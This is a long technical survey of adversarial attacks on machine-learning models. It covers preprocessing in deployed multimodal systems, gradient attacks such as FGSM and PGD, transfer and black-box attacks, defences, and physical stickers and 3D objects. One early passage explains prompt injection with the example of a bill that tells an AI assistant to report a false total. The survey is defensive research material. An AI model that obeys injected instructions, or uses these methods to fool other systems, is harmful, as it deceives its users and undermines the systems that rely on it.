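# Adversarial inputs to image, language and multimodal models, from preprocessing to serving

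## How an input travels through a deployed system

An adversarial input is an input deliberately built to make a machine-learning system fail. It may be a photograph altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it, or a document containing text that diverts a chatbot from its task. Researchers demonstrated such failures in spam filters in 2004 and in neural networks from 2013, and their study became a field called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, reports more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

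Much of this research tests a model on its own, by giving it an array of numbers and examining the output. Users of a commercial service instead upload a file, which several programs transform before it reaches the model. Any of these programs can weaken an attack or make a new one possible.

### From photograph to answer

Suppose someone photographs a restaurant bill, uploads the picture to an AI assistant and asks for the total. The phone saves the picture as a compressed file, usually a JPEG. The service first runs a decoder, which expands the file into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A typical phone picture is 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, or 12 million in total. This is more than a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and produces text) normally accepts, so the next program shrinks the picture or cuts it into pieces.

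Products differ in how they resize and divide images before the model processes them. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the settings for LFM2-VL, a family of small vision-language models built for phones and laptops. The software keeps an image whole if it has no more pixels than a 512 × 512 square, whatever its shape, so a 1,024 × 256 image qualifies. It resizes such an image only to make both sides divide evenly into the blocks that the next stage needs. It reshapes a larger image to the nearest supported aspect ratio and cuts it into 2 to 10 tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. It can also add a thumbnail of the whole image, since each tile shows only part of the scene.

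Ten tiles hold about 2.6 million pixels, so the model receives at most 22% as many pixels of the bill as the uploaded file contained. This reduction may erase small print or a small adversarial change.

Each tile then goes to the vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder in LFM2-VL divides the tile into patches and produces one vector per patch. A small network called a connector then combines every four vectors into one and converts the result to the length that the language model expects. The resulting vectors are image tokens. A token is the unit that a language model processes, and it can represent part of an image or a piece of a word. An untiled image becomes 128 to 256 tokens and a heavily tiled one about 2,800, which is consistent with ten tiles and a thumbnail at up to 256 tokens each (2,816 in total).

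The question goes through fewer steps. A tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed list (65,536 entries in LFM2) and replaces each piece with its number. Text and image tokens then form a single sequence, in which special tokens mark where the image starts and ends and where each tile belongs. The language model processes this sequence as vectors.

The language model first processes the whole sequence, then generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, its attention layers compare the current position with all earlier ones, using stored vectors called keys and values. The software keeps these vectors in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache's size can be estimated from the published dimensions of LFM2-2.6B, the language model inside the largest LFM2-VL. Each of its eight attention layers stores eight keys and eight values of 64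 numbers per token, for a total of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, a heavily tiled photograph fills about 46 megabytes.

The wait for the first word of the answer also depends on the token count. Liquid AI measured LFM2-2.6B on a Samsung Galaxy S25 phone processing short prompts at 143 tokens per second and longer ones at 116. At those rates, 256 image tokens take about two seconds and 2,800 take 20 to 24 seconds, not counting the vision encoder's work.

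A phone runs one request at a time. On a server, a single request would leave most of a graphics processor idle, so software that serves thousands of users groups requests into a batch and computes them together, with a separate stretch of KV cache for each. Many servers also keep the cache for text that recurs across requests, such as an operator's standing instructions, and this sharing later turned out to be a weakness. When the model finishes, the server converts the output tokens back into text, often runs a filter over it, and returns each answer to the user who asked.

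### Notation

Let x be the input that a user sends, here the picture and the question. Let t be the preprocessing, meaning everything that happens to x before the model receives it, and let f be the model, including its vision encoder. The answer is then f(t(x)). An attacker adds a perturbation δ and sends x + δ, usually under a size limit:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The subscript p determines how the size of δ is measured. With p = ∞, ε limits the largest change in any single number, so ε = 8 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 steps out of 255. With p = 0, ε limits how many numbers change, and with p = 2, it limits the ordinary length of δ as a vector. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) uses a separate δ and ε for each type of input, since a limit on pixel values doesn't work for words.

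Let L be a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given answer. In an untargeted attack, the attacker seeks any wrong output and chooses the δ that maximizes L(f(t(x + δ)), y), where y is the correct answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks a specific output y′ and chooses the δ that minimizes L(f(t(x + δ)), y′). Gradient methods search for δ by using the model's internals to compute which small changes move the loss fastest.

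Jain and colleagues write these formulas without t, as is common in the literature. The omission matters for a deployed system because ε limits the change to the uploaded picture, while the model computes on t(x + δ). If a resizer replaces every block of 4 × 4 pixels with its average, a change of 80 steps in one pixel shrinks to 5. If an attacker with ε = 8 raises half the pixels in a block by 8 and lowers the other half by 8, the changes cancel and the model receives the same input as it would from the original picture. Preprocessing can also help the attacker, as in resizing attacks, which hide an image that appears only once t has shrunk the upload.

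When a correctly isolated server processes a batch of inputs x₁ to xₙ, user i receives f(t(xᵢ)) whatever the other users have sent, apart from tiny rounding differences and any randomness in the choice of words. This isolation applies to the content of the answer but not its timing. Requests share processors, so one user's wait nearly always depends on what others are doing.

### What an attacker may want and know

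The most familiar goal is a wrong output, such as a false total for the bill. An attacker may instead want to slow the system or raise its running costs by sending inputs that take unusually long to process, or to extract information, such as another person's data or the operator's hidden instructions. Vassilev and colleagues classify these goals under integrity, availability and privacy, respectively, though traditional computer security more often calls the last one confidentiality. For generative systems they add misuse, in which users get around the operator's restrictions on a model's output. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak.

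Prompt injection can serve any of these goals. It is text or other content in the input data that the model treats as an instruction. It would be a prompt injection if the restaurant had printed a sentence at the foot of the bill telling AI assistants to report a different total, and the assistant complied. This can happen because the user's request and the words in the photograph reach the language model in the single sequence of tokens described above, with no firm boundary between command and data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text typed into a form. They call an injection direct when it comes from the system's user and indirect when a third party plants it in material that the system later takes in. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

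Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows all the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial access, such as a copy of the vision encoder but not the language model behind it. Black-box attackers often build their inputs using a surrogate, a model they can inspect. They then rely on transfer, the tendency of some adversarial inputs to work on models other than the one used to build them.

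An attacker can know a deployed system's model f without knowing its preprocessing t. Liquid AI released the weights of LFM2-VL, so anyone can attack the model as a white box. But an operator can change the preprocessing without changing the weights. Liquid AI did this in its own tests, shrinking images or capping the number of tiles to save time. Accuracy fell only slightly on general image questions and more on tasks that depend on fine detail. An attacker who has the exact model but assumes the wrong tile limit will optimize the attack for a different input from the one the model receives.

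Black-box attacks make up much of the recent literature. Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed only black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, while 9 mixed several assumptions. Outside the laboratory, attackers may not need optimization. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

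### How two taxonomies divide the field

NIST's taxonomy and the March 2026 survey by Jain and colleagues both organize attacks mainly by what the attacker wants, but they set different boundaries between categories.

| | Vassilev and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Predictive and generative AI, in separate branches | Multimodal models built around a language model |
| Main classes | Availability, integrity, privacy; for generative AI also misuse | Integrity; safety and jailbreaks; control and injection; poisoning and backdoors |
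| Attacker's knowledge | A separate dimension | A separate dimension |
| Delay and cost | Under availability | No class |
| Preprocessing | Among the defences | Among the defences; input handling also appears as a source of weakness |
| Serving | Outside the scope, apart from attacks through the model | No class |

The survey's classes are fairly even in size: 20 of the 65 studies concern integrity, 21 safety, 14 control and 11 poisoning, with one study in two classes. The input types are much less balanced, with images or video in 58 studies and audio in 9. Jain and colleagues regard this as a gap in research coverage, and it does not show that audio is safer. They also left out work on privacy leakage that was not framed as an adversarial attack, which helps explain why leaked information has no class of its own.

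Both taxonomies include poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the model before deployment, whereas an adversarial input leaves the trained model unchanged. Hardware attacks such as Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, tamper with the machine and do not need a misleading input.

NIST's scheme covers delay more explicitly. Its predictive branch lists energy-latency attacks, which drive up a model's computation and require only black-box access. In the generative branch, an injected instruction can make a model carry out a long task before it answers. In both cases, the model's own computation causes the delay. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform, which includes queues, batches and shared caches, to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies.

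Preprocessing appears in both works chiefly as protection. Jain and colleagues describe feature squeezing, in which a defender compares the model's predictions before and after a simple operation such as smoothing the image or reducing its colour depth; a large difference suggests an attack. They judge such defences cheap but only partial against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. NIST's examples for language models include paraphrasing a prompt or splitting it into different tokens, at some cost in money or quality. The survey comes closer to treating input handling as a target when it discusses models that misread text inside images, but it traces the fault to the model's encoders and text recognition. Neither classification has a category for attacks in which ordinary resizing or decoding produces the harmful input. (NIST has acknowledged an error on the page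 where the attack index of Vassilev and colleagues begins, so the list may yet change.)

This division of labour makes sense because a flaw in an image decoder is an ordinary software bug, and security engineers have long experience with those. But some failures arise from the software and the model together. An image that changes its meaning when resized exploits no bug in the resizer, which works as intended, and no particular fault in the model, which may describe the resized picture correctly. Vassilev and colleagues leave open whether AI security involves considerations that fall outside both adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity.

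## Small changes to images, 2013–2018

Much of the theory of adversarial inputs comes from work on image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers worked out how to compute such inputs, found that one input often works against several models, and broke most of the proposed defences. They bypassed preprocessing in nearly all these experiments, so x here means the array of pixel values that f receives.

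### Two papers from 2013

Spammers and malware writers were already disguising their messages and files to get past learned filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) treated this evasion as an optimization problem. A detector computes a score g(x) and flags the input as malicious if the score is high enough. The attacker starts from a malicious input x₀ and looks for the input with the lowest score within a distance d_max of x₀. To find it, the attacker follows the gradient of g downhill in small steps, moving back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

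Biggio and colleagues tested this on malicious-PDF detectors that counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Deleting content could corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. A linear support vector machine (a classifier with a flat boundary between its classes) missed nearly all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker without access to the detector's parameters did almost as well with a surrogate detector trained on 100 samples. In a simpler demonstration, the method altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier labelled it "7". The total change could not exceed 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, an average of 6.4 out of 255 per pixel.

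The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported a similar weakness in deep networks, which had recently become the best image classifiers. They took photographs that the network AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 steps out of 255. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled the published examples "ostrich". The search succeeded on every image they tried in every network they studied.

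This was surprising because the networks did so well on new photographs. A model that can recognize a car from an unfamiliar angle ought to keep recognizing it after an invisible change to the photograph. Tests with random noise had not revealed the weakness either. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, enough to make them hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes computed for that network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, which suggested that the weakness was not specific to one network's weights.

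### Stating the problem

Given an input x that the model classifies correctly, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

In a targeted attack, the first condition becomes f(x + δ) = y′. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and minimized the length of δ, while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. Most later work instead fixes ε and maximizes the loss, usually with p = ∞.

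The limit is a crude substitute for the requirement that a person would still give the picture its original label, which nobody can write as a formula. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values by more than a typical ε, but the subject stays obvious. A limit of more than half the full range of pixel values would let an attacker turn any picture uniformly grey. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the p = ∞ limit but called for broader measures of visual similarity. Attackers who use stickers or printed objects ignore such limits.

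### One gradient step, then many

Szegedy and colleagues needed a slow numerical search for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method. For a small δ, the loss changes by approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to input value i. Each δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε. The sum is therefore largest when δᵢ equals ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative:

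δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Every pixel changes by the full amount, even those with very little influence. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, as in training, except that the pass ends at the input and does not adjust the weights.

In the best-known example, the method made the network GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon, though no pixel value changed by more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so an operator couldn't screen out the errors by rejecting uncertain answers.

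The formula relies on the loss being roughly linear between x and x + δ. Over longer distances the loss is not linear, and a single step can go in the wrong direction. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an error rate of about 63–69% on ImageNet photographs for ε from 2 to 32, so a sixteenfold increase in the permitted change made a difference of only a few percentage points. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

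Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 in their tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 photographs. Starting from the original picture, a pixel could reach its limit in four steps. The remaining steps could revise earlier changes, because the best direction for one pixel depends on the current values of the others.

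An iterative search can still stop at a poor solution. To test how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should also resist other such attacks. They had no proof, and there could be rare perturbations with much higher loss that gradient-based searches miss. PGD nevertheless became the standard attack for evaluating defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

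### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why a change too small to notice can have a large effect. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and chooses one of two labels based on whether the score is positive. A 224 × 224 pixel image with three colour channels has 150,528 input values, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031.

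The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative one. A single change shifts the score by only about 0.0003. But all the shifts have the same direction, and together they come to

150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47

A shift of 47 is very large for this classifier. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the picture, typical scores would lie within a few units of zero. The shift would turn even a score of +20 into −27, although +20 corresponds to an error probability of about two in a billion under the usual conversion to probabilities.

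Goodfellow and colleagues showed that changing each of a linear model's n inputs by at most ε can shift its output by up to εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. For a fixed ε, the shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With the same average weight size and ε, the shift for a 28 × 28 digit would be only 0.25.

The calculation also explains why random noise has so little effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value rises or falls by 8/255, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.12. This is nearly 400 times smaller than the shift the attacker produces, although each value changes by the same amount in both cases.

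In this example δ depends on the weights and the desired direction but not on the image, so the attacker can reuse it on any image with the same label. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues expected some of this to carry over. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues confirmed it in 2016 with universal perturbations, each of which is a single δ that changes the model's label for many different images. Liu, Chen and colleagues write in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) that these perturbations also worked across different ImageNet models, though the experiments covered only untargeted attacks. An attacker can compute such a perturbation in advance and needs no gradient for each new image.

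### From one model to another

Szegedy and colleagues made the first measurements of transfer in deep networks. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half and trained two networks of different shapes on the first half. They trained a third network, with the same shape as the first, on the second half. They then altered test digits until the first network got all of them wrong. The second network misclassified 26.2% of these images and the third 5.9%, compared with 2.4–2.6% under random noise of similar size.

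The effect on the third network was small. Enlarging the perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error rates to 98% and 43%, while noise of the same size still caused under 3% error. A perturbation just large enough to fool the model it was made for is unlikely to fool others, and a larger one has a better chance.

This let attackers work without the target's gradients. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested this approach on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and MetaMind trained a classifier that was 94.97% accurate and returned only a label for each image. They trained a surrogate model on the classifier's labels, starting with 150 digits and adding synthetic variations. They then applied the fast gradient sign method to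 the surrogate. MetaMind's classifier misclassified up to 84.24% of the resulting images.

A surrogate could produce effective adversarial images even if it was not very accurate. Papernot and colleagues built another surrogate from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, yet its adversarial images fooled MetaMind's classifier up to 78.72% of the time. They attributed this to the similarity between the two models' class boundaries, which matters more here than the surrogate's overall accuracy.

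They also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. Using 800 queries for each surrogate, they produced adversarial images that Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), identifies Amazon's method as logistic regression, a linear model, so the attack also transferred to a model that was not a neural network.

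The targets of these attacks were small classifiers that the researchers had the companies' services train for the purpose, though the results are sometimes cited as attacks on the companies' own recognition products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes Google's Prediction API, which was intended for a customer's own data, from its Cloud Vision API, which came already trained. The attacks on the small classifiers also used large perturbations, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the digits remained legible.

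Liu and colleagues moved to ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, and compared five well-known networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When an untargeted attack was built on one network, each of the others misclassified 61–95% of the images. Targeted attacks transferred far less, with other networks giving the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time. Larger perturbations did not help. An untargeted attack succeeds if the second network gives any of the 999 wrong labels, but a targeted attack needs it to make the same mistake as the first.

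They improved on this by attacking an ensemble, with a single perturbation that had to fool several models. Such a perturbation can't depend much on one model's peculiarities, so it is more likely to exploit something that an unseen model shares. When four networks served as surrogates, the fifth gave the attacker's chosen label for 11–46% of the images. In untargeted attacks, the fifth network classified at most 6% of the images correctly.

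The targeted ensemble images were also more distorted, with an average change of about 30 steps out of 255, compared with 23 for those built on a single network. In these experiments, almost invisible perturbations averaging less than 2 steps, like those Szegedy and colleagues had found for AlexNet, seldom transferred reliably.

Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. Of the targeted images built on the ensemble, 76% received labels unrelated to the picture and 18% received labels close to the intended one. For images built on a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged closeness by eye because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's. The Clarifai results were better evidence of a threat to deployed systems than the digit experiments, because Clarifai had trained the model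 itself.

### Explanations and objections

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs lie in extremely rare "pockets". A test set would almost never contain one, yet nearly every image would be close to one, just as every real number is close to a rational number. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that nothing would make independently trained models share the same pockets. They also moved an image along the gradient direction and found that the model mislabeled it over a broad, continuous stretch.

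"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Researchers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so around each image, small changes to many pixels add up approximately as they would in a linear model. Different networks that learn the same task would also resemble the same linear classifier, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights would be aligned with the others'.

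The paper tested this by showing two simpler models images that had fooled a deep network. When a linear classifier also misclassified an image, it chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only near learned points, the rate was 54.3%.

The main objection to the idea that transfer depends on similar weights came from experiments on larger models. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of their five ImageNet networks and found them almost at right angles to each other, whereas similar weights should have produced gradients that pointed in similar directions. However, the regions in which each network gave the correct label had boundaries that lined up well, which partly explains why an image that leaves one region tends to leave the others.

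This does not rule out linearity entirely, because a slight alignment can matter when there are so many dimensions. Suppose a second linear classifier has weights of the same size as the one above, with signs that agree at 52.5% of the inputs. The cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights is only 0.05, so they are nearly at right angles. The perturbation would still shift the second score by about 2.4, or twenty times as much as random noise. Linearity does not explain why training gives weight to patterns that people cannot see.

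Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that such patterns do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning the average of y·φ(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst permitted δ for every input. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Training rewards a model for accuracy alone, so the model uses both kinds. Models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

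Their main experiment used training data that appeared to be mislabelled. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set and trained a new classifier on the altered pictures. The new classifier achieved good accuracy on unaltered pictures with correct labels. Only the small perturbations connected the training pictures to their labels, so the perturbations must have contained information that also helps identify real cats.

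In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features used by a model that already resisted attack. A new model trained on these pictures in the ordinary way gained some resistance, which suggests that vulnerability to attack comes partly from the data.

The main objection is that not every adversarial input works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, citing Nakkiran, who had constructed adversarial examples from which a new model learned nothing useful. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call such cases adversarial bugs, meaning weaknesses specific to one trained model. They detected these bugs by training more copies of the model from different random starting points and checking whether the perturbation also changed the copies' outputs. Weak attacks often relied on bugs,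 while stronger ones mostly changed predictive features.

Crawford and colleagues also applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training to adversarial images. Ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time. Images designed not to transfer kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% went back to the correct label. Evidently, the kinds of changes that preprocessing can make disrupt some adversarial inputs much more than others.

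They also found a limit to the second experiment. At ε = 8/255, accuracy under attack was 61.6% for a network trained directly to resist attacks, but 2.0% for one trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures. They concluded that non-robust features remained in the supposedly robust data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also raises doubt about how useful the non-robust features are. If they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

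The evidence fits a mixture of causes better than any single one. Predictive but fragile features explain adversarial inputs that transfer between models well, and blind spots explain many of those that don't transfer. Linearity describes how small changes add up in both cases.

### Training on attacks

If ordinary training rewards a model for using fragile features, one remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original images and the loss on images altered by the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, the error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the model's average confidence when it made a mistake was still 81.4%.

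Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two nested parts. Let θ be the model's parameters:

minimize over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

The inner part is an attack, which finds the permitted perturbation with the highest loss. The outer part is training, which adjusts the parameters to minimize that loss. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current model and then updates the model on the perturbed images. With seven PGD steps, this takes about eight gradient calculations where ordinary training takes one.

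The success of adversarial training depends on the strength of the inner attack. Networks trained on fast gradient sign images with a large ε learned to recognize that narrow type of perturbation and had no resistance to PGD. It also depends on the size of the network, because a boundary that stays clear of a whole region around each image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

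Mądry and colleagues tested their best networks with ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and ε = 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10:

| Test | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, white-box | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD, white-box | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The CIFAR-10 column shows how much the choice of attack affects the apparent strength of a defence. An evaluation using only the fast gradient sign method would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, where the same type of network reached 95.2% after standard training. These results are from 2017, on very small pictures, and later methods have improved on them.

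The protection also depends on the chosen limit, ε. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply when ε rose slightly above the value used in training. Adversarial training also does not prove that a network is safe within the limit, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation. Adversarial training remained the most dependable defence of the period, and developers later applied it to the vision encoders of multimodal models.

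### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences made the model's mistakes harder to find without removing them. Papernot and colleagues called this gradient masking. If a model's output is almost flat around an image, or changes in abrupt jumps, the gradient there gives an attacker no useful direction, but a small change to the image may still produce a wrong answer.

Biggio and colleagues had seen the effect in 2013 in neural networks with no defence. The networks seemed much harder to evade than the support vector machines because their scores were flat far from the boundary, so the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, the attack evaded the networks far more often.

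Attackers can also get around the problem through transfer, because a surrogate has its own gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on adversarial images with ε = 0.15 and then attacked it with ε = 0.3. The fast gradient sign method succeeded 10% of the time when they applied it directly to the classifier and 39% when they built the images on a surrogate. An attacker who knows all the parameters can also build a surrogate, so if a black-box attack does better, the white-box test was too weak. Training with ε = 0.3 gave more genuine protection, with both attacks succeeding about 1% of the time.

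They found the same pattern in defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier one. Distillation stopped fast gradient sign attacks computed on the protected model, but adversarial images computed on an undistilled surrogate still fooled it at every setting they tried. The 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples* describes similar results for other networks trained on fast gradient sign images.

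Weak tests could lead to impossible claims about accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues pointed to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At that limit, an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey, so a classifier has no way to tell them apart. The reported accuracy came from tests using only the fast gradient sign method, which does not turn images plain grey.

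In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all with claims of white-box security. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was among the nine and did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

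Several of the broken defences preprocessed the picture before the model received it, by compressing it, reducing its colour depth or resizing it at random. Some of these operations have no usable gradient because they round numbers, and a rounding function is flat almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the real operation when computing the model's output, but substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A compressed picture looks much like the original, so even an approximation that left the picture unchanged could be accurate enough. Against random operations, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, which favours perturbations that still work under most of them.

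Since these adaptive attacks, a defender who claims that resizing or compression protects a model has had to test that defense against an attacker who optimizes the perturbation δ through both the preprocessing t and the model f, as f(t(x + δ)), rather than through f alone.

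## Patches, objects, text and sound, 2016–2021

Most of the experiments described so far let attackers set the model's input values directly but limited how much each value could change. Many real attackers don't have that control or face that limit. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't choose the pixel values that a passing car's camera will record, but can make the sticker as conspicuous as they like. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers studied such cases, replacing ε with limits that suited each attacker.

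### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether small perturbations still work when seen through a camera. They printed ordinary and adversarial ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone, and gave the cropped results to Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the perturbations. In the notation f(t(x + δ)), the printer and the camera are part of t. The researchers did not design the perturbations to withstand printing or photographing.

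The fast gradient sign method with ε = 16 lowered accuracy to 36.3% on the digital files and 36.4% on the photographs, compared with 79.8% on photographs of the unaltered pictures. An iterative attack that targeted the least likely label lowered accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs. With ε = 2, accuracy on photographs of this attack's pictures was 68.6%, close to the 71.6% for unaltered pictures. Each figure comes from about 100 pictures, so a difference of a few percentage points means little, but the gap between the two methods is much larger.

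Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks rely on fine combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing tend to destroy. When they simulated individual image changes on a computer, adjusting brightness or contrast seldom restored the correct label, but blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it for up to 80–90% of the images from iterative attacks.

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the test conditions favoured the attacker, with the camera pointing almost straight at the page. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with a newer phone and found that printing destroyed ordinary perturbations from both one-step and many-step attacks. When the same attacks accounted for printing and photographing, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, with ε no higher than 16.

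### Averaging over viewing conditions

A perturbation computed for one view of an object may fail when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimizing for many views at once. They replaced the single t with a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, changes of distance and lighting, and camera noise. They then looked for the altered input x′ that minimizes

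average over t from T of [ L(f(t(x′)), y′) + λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term is the loss for the attacker's chosen label y′. The second is the visible difference d between the altered and original inputs after the transformation, weighted by λ. The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so at each step they draw a batch of random transformations, compute the gradient through each one and follow the mean. This method is called expectation over transformation. Athalye and two other researchers used the same averaging in 2018 against defences that altered images at random.

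For a solid object, x is the coloured pattern on its surface, and t draws the object from a particular viewpoint. Each pixel in the resulting image is a weighted sum of pixels in the pattern plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues tried this on ten 3D models with 20 target labels each. On average, Inception v3 assigned the target label to 83.4% of random views.

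They then 3D-printed two objects, adding the printer's colour errors to the simulated conditions, and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle, the intended label, in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and classified it correctly in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 31 and classified it correctly in 10. With this method, a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation.

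### Stickers and patches

An attacker who tampers with a road sign can't alter the scenery behind it, so *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) used a mask to confine the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign. The attack averaged the loss over simulated changes and real photographs taken at different distances and angles, and penalized colours that a printer can't reproduce. It produced black and white stickers that were plainly visible but resembled graffiti, so a passer-by probably wouldn't find them suspicious.

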